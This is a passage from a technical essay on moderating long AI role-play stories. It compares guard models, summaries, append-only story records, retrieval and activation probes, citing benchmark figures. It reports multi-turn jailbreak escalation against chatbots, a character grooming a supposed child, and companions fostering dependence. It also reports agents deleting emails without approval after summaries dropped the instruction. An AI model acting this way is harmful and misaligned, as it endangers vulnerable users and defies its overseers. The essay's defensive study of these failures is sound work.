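Liao and colleagues instructed the simulated users in CompanionSafe to steer towards the harmful behaviour and to keep up the pressure when the companion deflected, so they did not behave like typical players. The results also depended heavily on which model played the user. On a subset of 130 settings and three companion models, the unsafe share was 5.1% with GPT-4o mini as the user and 18.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Liao and colleagues chose Gemini because it produced the most failures. That is reasonable for a stress test, but it means the 28% doesn't estimate how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

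Persistence had a similar effect in a test of ChatGPT by the Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaign group. According to Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, researchers with accounts registered to 13-year-olds asked 120 questions about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. They judged 41% of the first answers harmful. When the first answer was safe, they kept asking for up to 20 minutes, often presenting the question as homework, research or fiction. By the end, 82% of the tests had produced a harmful answer. Again, the design doesn't separate the effect of fictional framing from that of repeated asking.

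The differences between companion models were larger than the effect of length. At seven turns, the unsafe share ranged from 5.4% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 57.9% for Qwen3-32B. Even GPT-5.6 Luna failed in 27% of the infidelity dialogues, where the companion might, for example, declare its love for someone other than the user. A novelist may want a character to do that. The physical aggression category also includes simulated violence, so most of the siege story would violate it. A fiction service could reuse the method but would need its own categories.

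Seven turns are also too few to predict what happens in a long story. In the second model in the table, the unsafe share never rises above 30%, however long the dialogue. If the supposedly safe settings had a risk of 0.1% per turn, that share would be only half a percentage point higher by turn seven, too little to notice in the experiment. By turn 300, it would be about 48%.

### Training a guard on the first bad reply

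A detector for gradual escalation has to reassess the conversation as it grows. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) describes one that scores the risk of the whole conversation so far after each turn and raises an alert the first time the score exceeds a threshold. In the siege story, such a detector would have 300 chances to raise a false alarm, and dilution could weaken it as the text grew. The paper also notes that some training datasets label attempts to get harmful content, while others label only successful attempts. A filter trained on attempts might flag a player even if the storytelling model had refused every time.

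Existing guards miss most harmful conversations of this kind. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) tested two guards on three collections of harmful multi-turn conversations, with each conversation cut off after the user's last message. Llama Guard flagged between 12% and 35% of them, depending on the collection, and Google's ShieldGemma between 13% and 30%. The paper's own detector did better on two of the collections but caught only 17% on the third.

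Liao and colleagues used the failures in their dialogues to train their own guard, CompanionGuard. For each unsafe dialogue, they found the first reply the judge had cited as harmful. The dialogue up to and including that reply became an unsafe example, and the dialogue up to the previous reply became a safe one. They trained Llama Guard 3 on 16,846 of these examples and tested it on another 857.

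The main measure is macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the 13 categories and for "safe", so that a rare category counts as much as a common one. The second column of the table covers only the decision between safe and unsafe. Every system in the table used the same 13 categories.

| | Macro-F1 | F1 for unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| CompanionGuard | 68.3 | 77.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.2 | 78.3 |
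| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.9 | 78.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 51.4 | 73.5 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 37.4 | 58.5 |
| Llama Guard 3, untrained | 20.2 | 26.4 |

CompanionGuard was much better than the best existing guard model, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, and better than the general models at naming the category. Naming the category is useful if the service responds differently to self-harm than to infidelity. At spotting unsafe replies, CompanionGuard was no better than two of the general models. Since 528 of the 857 test examples were unsafe, a filter that flagged everything would have an F1 of 76.2 in the second column, almost the same as CompanionGuard's.

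The researchers also trained a version on full dialogues instead of cutting them at the first bad reply. Cutting them raised macro-F1 by only one point but lowered the false alarm rate from 45.9% to 27.1%. Recall also appears to have fallen, from about 80% to 74%, based on the published accuracy figures. Cutting the dialogues may still be better for fiction. Even at 27%, a filter that checked the storytelling model's 150 turns in the siege story would raise about 40 false alarms. The rate on ordinary fiction is probably lower, because every safe example in the test came from a dialogue that was about to fail.

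Some of those false alarms may have been correct detections. CompanionGuard had to check for all 13 categories, while the judge that supplied the labels checked only for the behaviour each setting was meant to test. A reply containing a different harm could therefore be labelled safe.

On real conversations, CompanionGuard improved on its starting point but missed most of the harm in at least one of two tests. The first test used CompanionHarm, a set of 1,391 dialogues, 420 of them harmful. Based on the published scores, recall rose from about 17% for Llama Guard 3 with the same policy to 32% for CompanionGuard, which had a false alarm rate of about 8%. Macro-F1 rose only slightly, from 17.3 to 19.1.

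The second test used the *AICompanionBench* dataset (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) of 2,123 conversations that users of the companion app Replika had posted on Reddit. F1 for unsafe conversations rose from 30.4 to 59.3, but flagging every conversation would have scored 87.7, because 78% of them are harmful.

Ren and colleagues also had 20 language models judge these conversations. Accuracy ranged from 26% to 86%. Most models had trouble with manipulation, and they often flagged harmless conversations. The researchers had selected conversations that at least four of six models considered unsafe, so the harmless ones were unusually likely to cause false alarms. The conversations averaged 378 characters, less than half of one turn in the siege story, so the dataset is a poor test of whether a guard can follow a long plot.

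### Kind words that harm the player

A story can harm a player without hostile language. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026), a language model played nine vulnerable users, including people with depression, eating disorders and post-traumatic stress, in conversations with the app Replika. Of Replika's 1,674 replies, 15.2% were harmful, and the app often echoed or normalised talk of self-harm. Yet its replies mostly expressed curiosity and caring, with almost no disapproval.

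Juneja and Lomidze judged each reply alongside the message before it, because validation that comforts one user can encourage another to continue. A filter that read only the reply would miss this difference. The previous message may be enough in many such cases, but in passage D the player may have disclosed their distress a hundred turns earlier. The study limited each scenario to 15 turns, so it could not test disclosures that far back.

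Other harm builds up through repetition. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, argue that one affectionate reply may be harmless while a long series fosters dependence. Their detectors therefore look for eight behaviours that can lead to psychological harm, such as claiming to have emotions or asking the user to stay for the AI's sake. They applied the detectors to 705 conversations from a study of delusions linked to chatbots. After one reply showed a behaviour, the next was 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely as an average reply to show it.

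This doesn't show that the first reply led to the second. As with the fragile settings in CompanionSafe, some conversations may contain more of the behaviour throughout. Akpinar and colleagues say that a single detection is not evidence of harm, and that nobody has yet shown which patterns predict harm.

Fiction makes behaviours such as claiming to have a physical body harder to detect. A language model that checked the Replika conversations for such claims flagged 26.7% of the replies. Of the flagged replies, 77% contained stage directions between asterisks, compared with 25% of the others. The model may have treated a character's hug as a literal claim by the AI to have a body. The researchers' smaller classifiers flagged fewer of these replies, perhaps because their training data excluded role-play.

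Real users can also feel better while a problem is developing. *Beyond Her* (Deng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) followed 102 people who used role-play companions for a week and then stopped for a week. Participants who began with more depression, loneliness or social anxiety felt some relief during use, but their moods fluctuated more, and in some cases their depressive symptoms were worse after they stopped. The timing and duration of flagged content in their conversations also varied more. Every participant used a companion, so the study can't show that the companions made anyone worse. But it suggests that a player's good mood at the end of a scene is weak evidence that the story is doing no harm.

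### When a filter deletes one message

Brinsa's article also retells a test of Character.AI in which a filter blocked one message but did not stop the conversation. *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025), by the campaign group ParentsTogether Action, gives the original account. Adult researchers from the group posed as five children aged 12 to 15 and spent about 50 hours talking with 50 characters. One told a character called Kai, who had said he was 21, that she was 12. The exchange became sexual, and the filter blocked one of Kai's messages. Kai then urged her to move to a "private chat", although the chat was already private, and told her how to do it.

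The filter correctly identified a prohibited message, but deleting it left the two characters' ages and the direction of the plot in place, and the storytelling model continued from there. In another conversation, the platform stopped a sexual scene between an adult character and a supposed 14-year-old, but the romance continued. AI Dungeon's method of replacing rejected continuations has the same weakness, because each replacement follows from the same story.

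ParentsTogether Action logged 669 harmful replies, 296 of them involving grooming or sexual exploitation. These numbers don't show how often children encountered such replies in ordinary use, because the researchers held longer conversations only with the 26 characters that had responded most freely, and they sometimes raised sensitive topics themselves. eSafety reports that users under 18 have had no access to open-ended chat with the platform's characters since 25 November 2025. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that more than 40 state attorneys general oppose its plan to sell users' stored chats.

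A service could treat a block in a grave category as evidence about the whole conversation. It could pause the scene, search the earlier turns for ages and check the age on the account before letting the model continue. A false flag would then harm the player far more than a deleted message would, because the player would lose the scene and someone might read the story. Since even a harmless long story produces some false flags, the service would have to reserve such checks for the gravest categories.

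The search would work only if the ages were still in the conversation. In another of the Character.AI tests, a character presented as a therapist asked a researcher her age. The platform stopped her from typing "13", although she had already told the character her age and had registered the account to a 13-year-old. The block kept her answer out of the conversation, where a later check would need it.

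## Can a summary or a record of story facts replace the full text?

If a service recorded a character's age when the story first gave it, a later check would not have to search the conversation for it. The filter could keep a short window for the newest turns, which it should still receive word for word. For the older text, the service can write a running summary, extract the facts into a story record, or retrieve the few passages that seem relevant.

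### What the filter receives

A running summary is a short account of the story so far. After each turn, a language model reads the old summary and the new text and writes a replacement. The filter then gets the policy, the summary and the latest turns. *Synthius-Mem* (2026), a paper on memory for chatbots, describes a version with a summary of about 2,500 tokens followed by the latest 500 tokens of dialogue.

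Suppose the filter for the siege story reads a 500-token summary and a window of four turns. It would read 1,700 tokens per turn, or 510,000 over the 300 turns. The summariser would read another 240,000 tokens and write 150,000. A filter that reread the whole story at every turn would read 13.5 million tokens.

A story record is a structured list of facts, such as characters, ages, relationships and setting. Some role-play systems already keep something similar for the plot. *Codified Finite-state Machines for Role-playing* (2026) describes one that maintains a character sheet, which a model rewrites as the story moves on. A rewritten sheet can lose facts in the same way as a summary, so a record for moderation should only add entries. Suppose that turn 12 of the siege introduces Wren, a squire aged fifteen. The record could then work like this:

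```
for each new turn t:
    for each fact in EXTRACT(t):             # "the squire is fifteen"
        who   = MATCH(fact.name, record)     # the squire = Wren
        entry = (value, turn t, exact sentence, who said it)
        if entry conflicts with an earlier one:
            apply a rule (for example, time has passed)
            if no rule fits, mark both as disputed
        ADD entry to record[who]             # never delete
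    cast  = characters who appear in turn t
    label = FILTER(policy, latest four turns, record[cast])
    if label depends on a disputed entry:
        reread the source turns, or ask a person
```

Matching is easy to get wrong. If the program fails to connect "the squire" with "Wren", the record will contain a fifteen-year-old squire and a separate Wren of unknown age. Attaching the source turn to each fact makes such errors easier to correct, because a second check can read the 200 words of turn 12 instead of the whole story.

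Retrieval stores the earlier text and selects from it. The service cuts the story into passages and converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each new turn *q*, it calculates the similarity of every earlier passage *m*:

sim(*m*, *q*) = *E*(*m*) · *E*(*q*) / (‖*E*(*m*)‖ ‖*E*(*q*)‖)

where *E* is the embedding. The filter gets the most similar passages along with the latest turns. One set-up in *Synthius-Mem* retrieves the three most similar sessions out of 19 to 32, or about 10–15% of the conversation. Their wording is intact, but the filter learns nothing about the other 85–90%.

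### Three passages, three designs

| | Running summary | Story record | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the warlord's threat | Probably identifies him as the villain | Lists him as an enemy commander | Probably finds his earlier scenes |
| B: the romantic scene | Gives the age only if every update kept it | Gives the age if extraction and matching worked | Finds the age only if the search looks for it |
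| C: the technical dialogue | Adds little to the latest turns | Adds little to the latest turns | Can collect earlier parts of the explanation |

Passage A is the easiest case for all three designs. The warlord's role matters to the plot and comes up often, so even a poor summary is likely to mention it. The filter still has to act on the information, and Alloula and colleagues found that safety judges often followed their training over a policy that conflicted with it.

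In passage C, the text that breaks the policy is already in the window. A summary that replaced the newest turns would hide the violation, because "the engineer teaches her apprentice" leaves out the detail that the policy prohibits. If the engineer spreads the explanation over many scenes, retrieval has an advantage over the other designs, because the earlier pieces concern the same subject as the newest one and a similarity search can put them side by side in their original wording.

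Passage B is hard for retrieval because the scene at turn 210 may have little in common with the sentence that gave Wren's age. If turn 12 is a roll call of the garrison, a search for text like the romantic scene will probably return other tender conversations. A better search would use a fixed question about each character present, such as "How old is Wren?"

Cruz (2025), in *Adaptive Focus Memory for Language Models*, describes a system that adds recency and importance to similarity. A small model labels each earlier message as critical, relevant or trivial. A relevant message that is *k* turns old gets the score

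*s* = sim × (0.4 + 0.4 × 0.5^(*k*/12))

The system aims to keep a message in full if it scores at least 0.45 and in compressed form if it scores at least 0.25. At turn 210, turn 12 is 198 turns old, so its recency term is almost zero and its score can't exceed 0.4. It therefore can't qualify in full, and it would need a similarity of about 0.63 to qualify in compressed form. If the small model had labelled it critical, its score would be 1 regardless of age or similarity.

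Cruz tested the system with a scripted conversation in which a traveller mentions a severe peanut allergy, discusses other subjects and finally asks what to eat in Thailand. To pass, the reply had to mention the allergy and take it seriously. The system passed 25 of 30 runs. Dropping old messages failed every run, as did compressing them by age. In a second conversation, the user finally asked for help with illegal tax evasion, and every method passed all 30 runs, including one that used only the last message. The allergy resembles passage B, where the deciding fact comes early, and the tax request resembles passage C. However, both conversations were scripted with benign filler, and the system took about 21 seconds to reply in each. The other methods that used the history took about 11 seconds in the first conversation and less than one second in the second.

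### Why the age needs a permanent field

A summary can lose a fact each time it is rewritten. If each rewrite keeps a given fact with probability *p*, independently of earlier rewrites, the fact survives *n* rewrites with probability *p*ⁿ.

| Kept at each update | After 198 updates (turn 12 to turn 210) | After 300 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 82% | 74% |
| 99% | 14% | 5% |

To keep a fact through 300 updates 99% of the time, the summariser could lose it only about once in 30,000 updates.

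These probabilities are assumptions, but Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, measured a similar loss in AI coding agents. Each time an agent's working history became too long, the agent replaced it with its own summary and continued. The task began with three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93 and the thirtieth omitted 2.65. The agents had explicit instructions to include constraints that should persist.

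The loss slowed after the first summary, which kept 69% of the rules. If each later summary had kept 69% of what remained, less than 3% of the rules would have been left by the tenth, but 36% were. These figures are averages across models that varied widely. Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73, so a service would have to measure the rate for its own summariser.

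Salle and colleagues suggest that a model's summary keeps the information needed to continue a task but can lose rules, which are needed only to continue it correctly. In support, they found that summaries of 44 real coding sessions lost 6% of the users' descriptions of what to build but 37% of their instructions about what to leave alone. Wren's age is similar, because the siege can continue without it and the summariser cannot predict at turn 12 that a romance will begin 198 turns later.

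If a summary mentions Wren but no age, the filter also can't tell whether the story never gave one or an update dropped it. A permanent age field would contain either "fifteen, turn 12" or "unknown", and the service could check romantic scenes more closely when a character's age is unknown.

Updating the summary less often would give it fewer chances to lose a fact, but each update would have to compress more text. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) inserted user instructions such as "show me the draft before sending anything" into long conversations and checked whether one summary kept them. On one set of conversations, retention reached about 90% when the text was 10,000 tokens long and fell as the text grew towards 100,000. If the siege summary were updated every 10,000 tokens and each update had a 90% chance of keeping the age, the age would have a 53%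 chance of surviving the six updates before turn 210.

### A record that only adds

A program that keeps an append-only record can lose a fact only by failing to extract it from the story. If the program catches 95% of stated ages, Wren's age has the same 95% chance of being in the record at turns 13, 210 and 300. If the story states the age a second time, the chance rises to 99.75%, assuming independent errors.

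Wang and colleagues also tested this approach and found that ordinary summaries kept only 17% of the inserted instructions on average. In a separate system, a small language model read each user message and added any lasting instruction to a registry, which the service then attached to the summary. The registry kept 90% to 95% of the instructions. On the hardest conversations, which were chains of about 128 separate WildChat conversations, ordinary summaries kept about 1%. Summarisers asked specifically for such instructions still kept less than 40%.

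This is good evidence for storing important statements separately, but it does not show that a story record would reach 90%. The experiment looked at one summary at a time, and the instructions were direct requests from users, whereas a story can give an age in passing or in a character's joke. The small model also read only the user's messages, while in interactive fiction the storytelling model may introduce most of the characters. Retention counts the instructions that the registry kept, not any that it wrongly added. An append-only record never removes a false entry, so if the program assigned the squire's age to a thirty-year-old captain, the filter could block every later romance involving the captain.

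Keeping a fact doesn't guarantee that a model will use it, either. In another of their experiments, an agent had to suggest which emails to delete but wait for approval before deleting any. It obeyed in all 100 sessions until a summary replaced its history, and then deleted emails without approval in 30. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the instruction. When the user repeated the instruction after the summary, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions.

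An append-only record also grows. At five facts per turn and 20 tokens per fact, the siege record would reach 30,000 tokens, a third of the length of the story. The filter needs only the entries for characters in the current scene, and only the fields that the policy uses, so the record can omit details such as the colour of Wren's horse.

### A test on scams

There appears to be no published test of these designs on fiction moderation. The closest experiment concerns scams that develop over a long chat. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (Adnan, Manjunath and Khare, 2026) describes a detector that updates a summary every few messages, and more often when the chat looks suspicious. The detector also receives recent messages and the results of checks on links and phone numbers.

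They tested it on 83 romance scams with a median length of 469 messages, and on a mixed set of 128 scams and 150 harmless chats with a median length of 11.

| What the detector used | Recall, long scams | Recall, short scams | False alarms, short chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each message alone | 7% | 25% | 0.7% |
| Last six messages | 48% | 61% | 0% |
| Full transcript | 98% | 97% | 1.3% |
| Summary alone | – | 94% | 4.7% |
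| Whole system with summary | 100% | 98% | 2.7% |

The gap between 48% and 100% is weaker evidence for the summary than it looks, because the two methods judged different parts of the chats. The six-message detector judged only the end. The whole system judged each chat repeatedly from the third message on, and a single alarm at any point counted as a detection. It raised half of its alarms on the long scams by the sixth message, when a six-message window would have contained the entire chat so far.

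Removing only the summary gives a fairer estimate of its effect, which is much smaller than the table suggests. Without it, recall on the long scams fell from 100% to 95%, a difference of about four scams, and the average first alarm came at message 14 instead of message 9.

The whole system matched the full transcript on accuracy and cost far less on long chats. Adnan and colleagues estimate that rereading a long chat every three messages would take 2.1 million tokens on average, compared with 94,000 for the summary. On short chats the summary cost about twice as much as the full text, so it would waste money for a service whose stories usually end after ten turns.

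When used alone, the summary tended to lose small details, including inconsistencies in who a person claimed to be, which is a warning for passage B. All the long chats were scams, so the experiment can't show how often repeated checks would raise a false alarm in 469 innocent messages. Scams also usually end with a request for money or information, which gives the detector a clear signal, while the scene at turn 210 looks entirely ordinary without Wren's age.

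### Summaries of summaries

A service can avoid hundreds of rewrites by summarising in layers. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how Anthropic has done this to look for misuse of a feature that lets Claude operate a computer. A model first reduces each interaction to a few hundred tokens. Another step combines many of these summaries, usually from one user, into a report on overall use, with a harm rating and citations to representative interactions. Human reviewers start with the report, then read the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

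The siege story could have one summary for every ten turns, one for every ten of those summaries, and a final one for the whole story. The fact from turn 12 would then go through three rewrites instead of 300. If each rewrite had a 99% chance of keeping the fact, it would survive all three 97% of the time. However, the later rewrites compress more and would probably lose more.

Members of the company's safety team judged 96% of the first-level summaries accurate enough to decide whether an interaction was harmful, and 98% complete enough. At that rate, the summaries of about six of the siege story's 300 turns would leave out something important. The ratings also depended on what seemed relevant to harm at the time, and a squire's age mentioned at a roll call might not seem relevant. Sumers and colleagues found the second-level reports harder to assess because they are more abstract, but reviewers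 who checked them against the interactions judged them highly reliable guides to overall patterns of use.

The system was built to find patterns such as click farms, where individually harmless actions add up to fraud. Gradual escalation in a story has the same structure, so layered summaries could help reviewers find it. They are less suited to deciding within seconds whether to show the next turn. Anthropic uses them to supplement ordinary classifiers.

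### Adding up weak signals

A service can keep only a score for each message, rather than a summary of the text, and look for a pattern in the scores. The game platform Roblox does this to detect grooming. According to TechSpot, its safety chief told the Associated Press that its older filters judged a single line or a few lines. Its newer system, Sentinel, compares the embedding of each message with two collections, one from ordinary chats and one from conversations that moderators removed for endangering children. ROOST, an organisation that publishes open-source safety tools, says that Sentinel adds up weak signals across a user's recent messages and passes suspicious patterns to a safety team.

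Roblox (2025) explains that Sentinel tracks the skewness of the scores because an average would hide a few bad messages among many harmless ones. Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is. It is calculated by cubing each score's difference from the mean, in standard deviations, and averaging the results. If 297 turns of a story score 0.1 and three score 0.9, the average is only 0.11 but the skewness is 9.8. If half the turns of a bloody siege score 0.9 and half score 0.1, the average is 0.5 and the skewness is zero.

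A filter that looked only at the skewness of the scores wouldn't flag a war story just for being violent throughout, but it could also miss a story that was prohibited from beginning to end, because both could have a skewness near zero. The filter would need the level of the scores as well.

According to Roblox, Sentinel contributed to about 1,200 reports of possible child exploitation in the first half of 2025, after trained analysts reviewed its flags. Sentinel's accuracy can't be judged from that number without a false alarm rate. Sentinel is also only partly comparable to a filter for fiction, because it looks for a real person approaching a real child, and a novel may contain a slow courtship with many of the same phrases. Passage B also has no weak signals to add up.

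*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) takes a similar approach to chatbot requests that escalate gradually. Its detector tracks how far the conversation has moved from its opening subject, how much sensitive information the conversation has accumulated, and whether the model is refusing less often.

They trained it on synthetic conversations and tested it on 750 attacks from a human-written set, plus 222 harmless chats. It ranked a random attack above a random harmless chat 92% of the time. Qwen3Guard, which read the full transcript, did so 99.7% of the time, and Llama Guard 3 did so 70% of the time. All of these conversations had only three user turns, so the full transcripts were short and dilution was hardly an issue. In fiction, the first signal would also cause false alarms, because a good story can move far from its opening subject without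 breaking any rule, as when a siege turns into a romance.

### Can anyone keep the facts of a long story straight?

A record of story facts depends on those facts staying stable, and AI narrators often contradict themselves. In *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026) turned 100 film synopses into interactive stories, each with a ledger of initial facts and a list of plot requirements. A simulated player tried to skip or rewrite parts of the plot. After each reply from the narrator, another model checked for contradictions, and the story ended at the first confirmed one.

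With GPT-5.2 as narrator, 42% of the stories were still going after 20 turns, which implies a contradiction in about 4% of turns. GPT-5.2 did best of the six models tested, all of which newer models have since surpassed. With GPT-4o mini and a cooperative player, 19 of 100 stories reached turn 100, which implies a contradiction in about 1.7% of turns, or five in a 300-turn story. These counts include ignored player actions and broken plot requirements as well as conflicting facts. Even so, the conflict step in the pseudocode would clearly run regularly.

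The checking procedure is close to a story record. After each reply, a model extracts new facts and marks outdated ones as negated, but keeps them so that the history can be traced. A possible conflict must pass a second check before it counts. Experts who reviewed the results for 100 stories disputed only four of the fact conflicts. That is encouraging for extraction and comparison, but the experts reviewed final results, which may not reveal facts that the record missed.

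When a system summarised its working history, broken plot requirements fell from 26% of stories to 4%, but the narrator ignored or misread the player's action in 38% of stories, up from 13%. Ma and colleagues think the summaries turned concrete actions into vague ones. Jørgensen, Tharmabalan and colleagues (2025), in *Static Vs. Agentic Game Master AI for Facilitating Solo Role-Playing Experiences*, also note that summarising a long campaign loses earlier details. Their game uses one AI agent as narrator and another as archivist, and the 12 people who tried it preferred it to a simpler version. An archive built for the plot could supply many of the facts a filter needs, but the service would have to add fields such as age.

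In the oldest relevant work, *Content Rating Classification for Fan Fiction*, Qiao and Pope (2022) trained classifiers to predict the audience ratings that writers had given their stories on the site Archive of Our Own. Across all the ratings, no classifier reached an F1 of 0.4. Separating stories for general audiences from the rest was easier, with an accuracy of nearly 70%.

More text generally helped, although doubling an excerpt from five sentences to ten raised the best F1 only from 0.38 to 0.40. Each excerpt carried the rating of the entire work, so a quiet breakfast from an explicit novel counted as explicit. Even a perfect reader could not work out that label without the rest of the book. The ratings were also unreliable. The researchers read 20 works marked for general audiences and thought 15 were mislabeled. Their classifiers were also much weaker than today's language models.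 The study therefore provides little evidence of how well a modern filter would rate fiction, but it shows why a test needs labels based on the passage itself and the story facts behind it.

### When the facts change or mislead

Summaries can make a fact vaguer without removing it. "Wren, fifteen" may become "young Wren" and later "the young soldier", and each version is a fair description of the one before. A service can prevent this by storing the decisive sentence word for word with its turn number. It could also check a sample of summaries against the original turns, as Anthropic's reviewers did.

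If players can edit the storytelling model's memory, they might delete Wren's age by accident while shortening the text, or deliberately to get past the filter. The service should therefore keep the moderation record separate from that memory and log each edit in it as a new entry, with the player as the source. Keeping such a record raises privacy questions about who may read it and for how long.

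Revisions within the story are harder, because many are legitimate. A player may correct a typing error at turn 13 or decide at turn 209 that Wren was thirty all along. *Generation-Based and Emotion-Reflected Memory Update* (2026), a paper on memory for long conversations, uses a prompt that instructs a model to delete an old sentence if a new one contradicts it. That is sensible for a chatbot that needs a user's current job, but in a moderation record it would let one line erase the fact from turn 12. The ledger used by Ma and colleagues keeps the old fact but leaves it out of later checks, so a filter using the same rule would also receive only "thirty".

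When a character's recorded age changes, the filter should receive both the old and new entries, along with the turn at which each was made. It could accept a correction made soon after the first entry, but treat a change just before a romantic scene as disputed. This rule would block some honest revisions, which is easier to justify for ages, where the possible violation is serious, than for a detail like the colour of a uniform.

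Characters and unreliable narrators may give false facts on purpose. For example, the narration might say that Wren is fifteen, and Wren might later tell a recruiter "I'm eighteen" to join the garrison. The record should therefore store who made each statement and give narration more weight than a character's claim. If Wren also narrates the story, that rule fails, and the service needs to read the source turns more closely or have a person decide.

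Time jumps make a correct age out of date. If turn 150 begins "ten years later", Wren is twenty-five and the romance at turn 210 is allowed. The permanent entry should therefore be "fifteen at turn 12", alongside a record of how much time has passed:

current age = 15 + (story time now − story time at turn 12)

If turn 210 is a flashback to the siege, Wren is fifteen again. Ma and colleagues limited their benchmark to stories told in order and left flashbacks for later work. A vague phrase such as "some years later" gives only a range. If it means at least two years, Wren is at least seventeen but may still be under eighteen, so the filter should treat the age as uncertain.

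Some stories never state a character's age but give clues, such as that she is in her second year at school or too young to enlist. The record can store the clue and an estimated range instead of an invented number. The estimate should allow for loose language, since a sergeant may call a forty-year-old soldier "my boy". If the range includes both children and adults when a romantic scene begins, the service can search the earlier turns for more clues before it decides. It shouldn't treat every missing age as evidence that a character is a child, because most fiction never gives the ages of its adults.

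### How to test the designs on fiction

A direct comparison could reuse the test for long windows, with pairs of stories that differ only in the early fact that makes a later scene allowed or prohibited. For each scene, the same filter would receive one of these inputs:

| Condition | Text given to the filter with the policy |
|---|---|
| Short window | Latest four turns |
| Full window | Entire story so far |
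| Running summary | Summary and latest four turns |
| Story record | Entries for the characters present and latest four turns |
| Retrieval | Most relevant earlier passages and latest four turns |
| Correct fact supplied | The deciding fact and latest four turns |

The summary, record and retrieval conditions should have the same token limit, for example 1,700, so that none does better just because it includes more text. In the last condition, researchers give the filter the relevant fact directly, which distinguishes lost facts from poor judgement. If the filter decides correctly with the fact but incorrectly with the summary, the problem is the summary. If it decides incorrectly in both cases, better memory won't help.

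Every condition should judge the same turns the same number of times, to avoid the unequal comparison in the scam experiment. The deciding fact should appear once in some stories and several times in others. Separate groups of stories would each include a revision, a false claim, a time jump or an implied age. Some stories should contain a prohibited passage like C, to check whether the extra context makes the filter too lenient.

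The researchers could test memory without writing prohibited scenes by giving the filter an invented rule, such as "no character under eighteen may drink wine", and having Wren raise a cup at turn 210. Alloula and colleagues found that most of their judges could follow an equally arbitrary ban on ball sports. A filter may behave differently when the subject is sexual or violent, so the researchers would then need to run a smaller test with real policy categories.

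About 200 pairs would be enough to distinguish 90% recall from 80% with reasonable confidence. The allowed versions in those pairs would give the false alarm rate on the same scenes. The researchers should also run the filter on every turn of some entirely harmless stories, because a design that looks accurate on one chosen scene may still interrupt most players before turn 300.

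## Can the storytelling model supply the context that the filter lacks?

When the storytelling model writes turn 210 of the siege, its input may include all 209 earlier turns, while a filter with a four-turn window gets about 800 words. The model may therefore have Wren's age available when it writes the romantic scene, even though the filter does not. A service can use the model's access to earlier turns by measuring its internal activity for signs of prohibited content, or by giving it written rules and relying on it to follow them.

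The storytelling model can also lack context, because a service may cut or summarise the old turns it sends to the model. If the service has cut turn 12 or left Wren's age out of a summary, the model has no more information about it than the filter does.

### How a probe works

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates layer by layer. Because attention draws on earlier tokens, the activations for a word at turn 210 can contain information from turn 12. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input instead of the text. Alain and Bengio introduced the simplest kind in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) to measure what each layer of a network represents. Training such a probe does not change the network.

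For each new turn, the check has four steps:

1. The storytelling model processes the text, which produces activations **x**ⱼ for each token *j*.
2. The probe gives each token a score, *z*ⱼ = **w** · **x**ⱼ + *b*. It has learned the weights **w** and the constant *b* from labelled examples.
3. The probe combines the token scores into one.
4. The service compares the result with a threshold.

Two common ways to combine the scores of *n* tokens are

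mean = (1/*n*) Σⱼ *z*ⱼ  and  maximum = maxⱼ *z*ⱼ

In principle, even a probe this simple could catch passage B. Suppose one pattern in the activations indicates romance and another indicates that a character in the scene is a child, each with a value of 0 or 1. A probe that adds the two values and subtracts 1.5 gives a positive score only when both patterns are present. This works only if the activations in the romantic scene still contain the age from turn 12, which nobody appears to have tested on long fiction. The paired stories that differ by one word in turn 12 would be a good test of this too.

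Normally, only the company that runs the storytelling model can see its activations, so a small game studio that rents a model can't add its own probe.

### A short violation in a long text

The choice between the mean and the maximum matters a great deal for token scores in a long story, as it does for chunk scores. Suppose passage C contains 60 tokens of prohibited detail that score 3 each, all other tokens score −3, and the threshold is 0. The last column describes a harmless story in which one token, perhaps the name of a poison, scores 3.

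| Rule | Passage C in a 300-token turn | Passage C in the 90,000-token story | Harmless story, one stray token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.8 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Maximum | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Highest average of 16 tokens in a row | 3.0 | 3.0 | −2.6 |

The mean misses the violation even within a single turn. The maximum finds it in the whole story but also flags the harmless story. Taking the highest average over short stretches avoids both errors here, although it would miss a violation only two or three tokens long.

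*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar trade-off at Google DeepMind. The researchers used probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and trained most of them only on short prompts. The long test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, ten times the length of the siege story, and were mainly computer code. The harmful ones contained such a request at the start, at the end or just before the last block of code.

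| Classifier | Recall, short prompts | Recall, long prompts | False alarms, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 86% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 89% | 98% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 90% | 12% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 91% | 99% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token average | 91% | 97% | 1.2% |
| Sum of 20 maximum scores | 90% | 100% | 82.1% |
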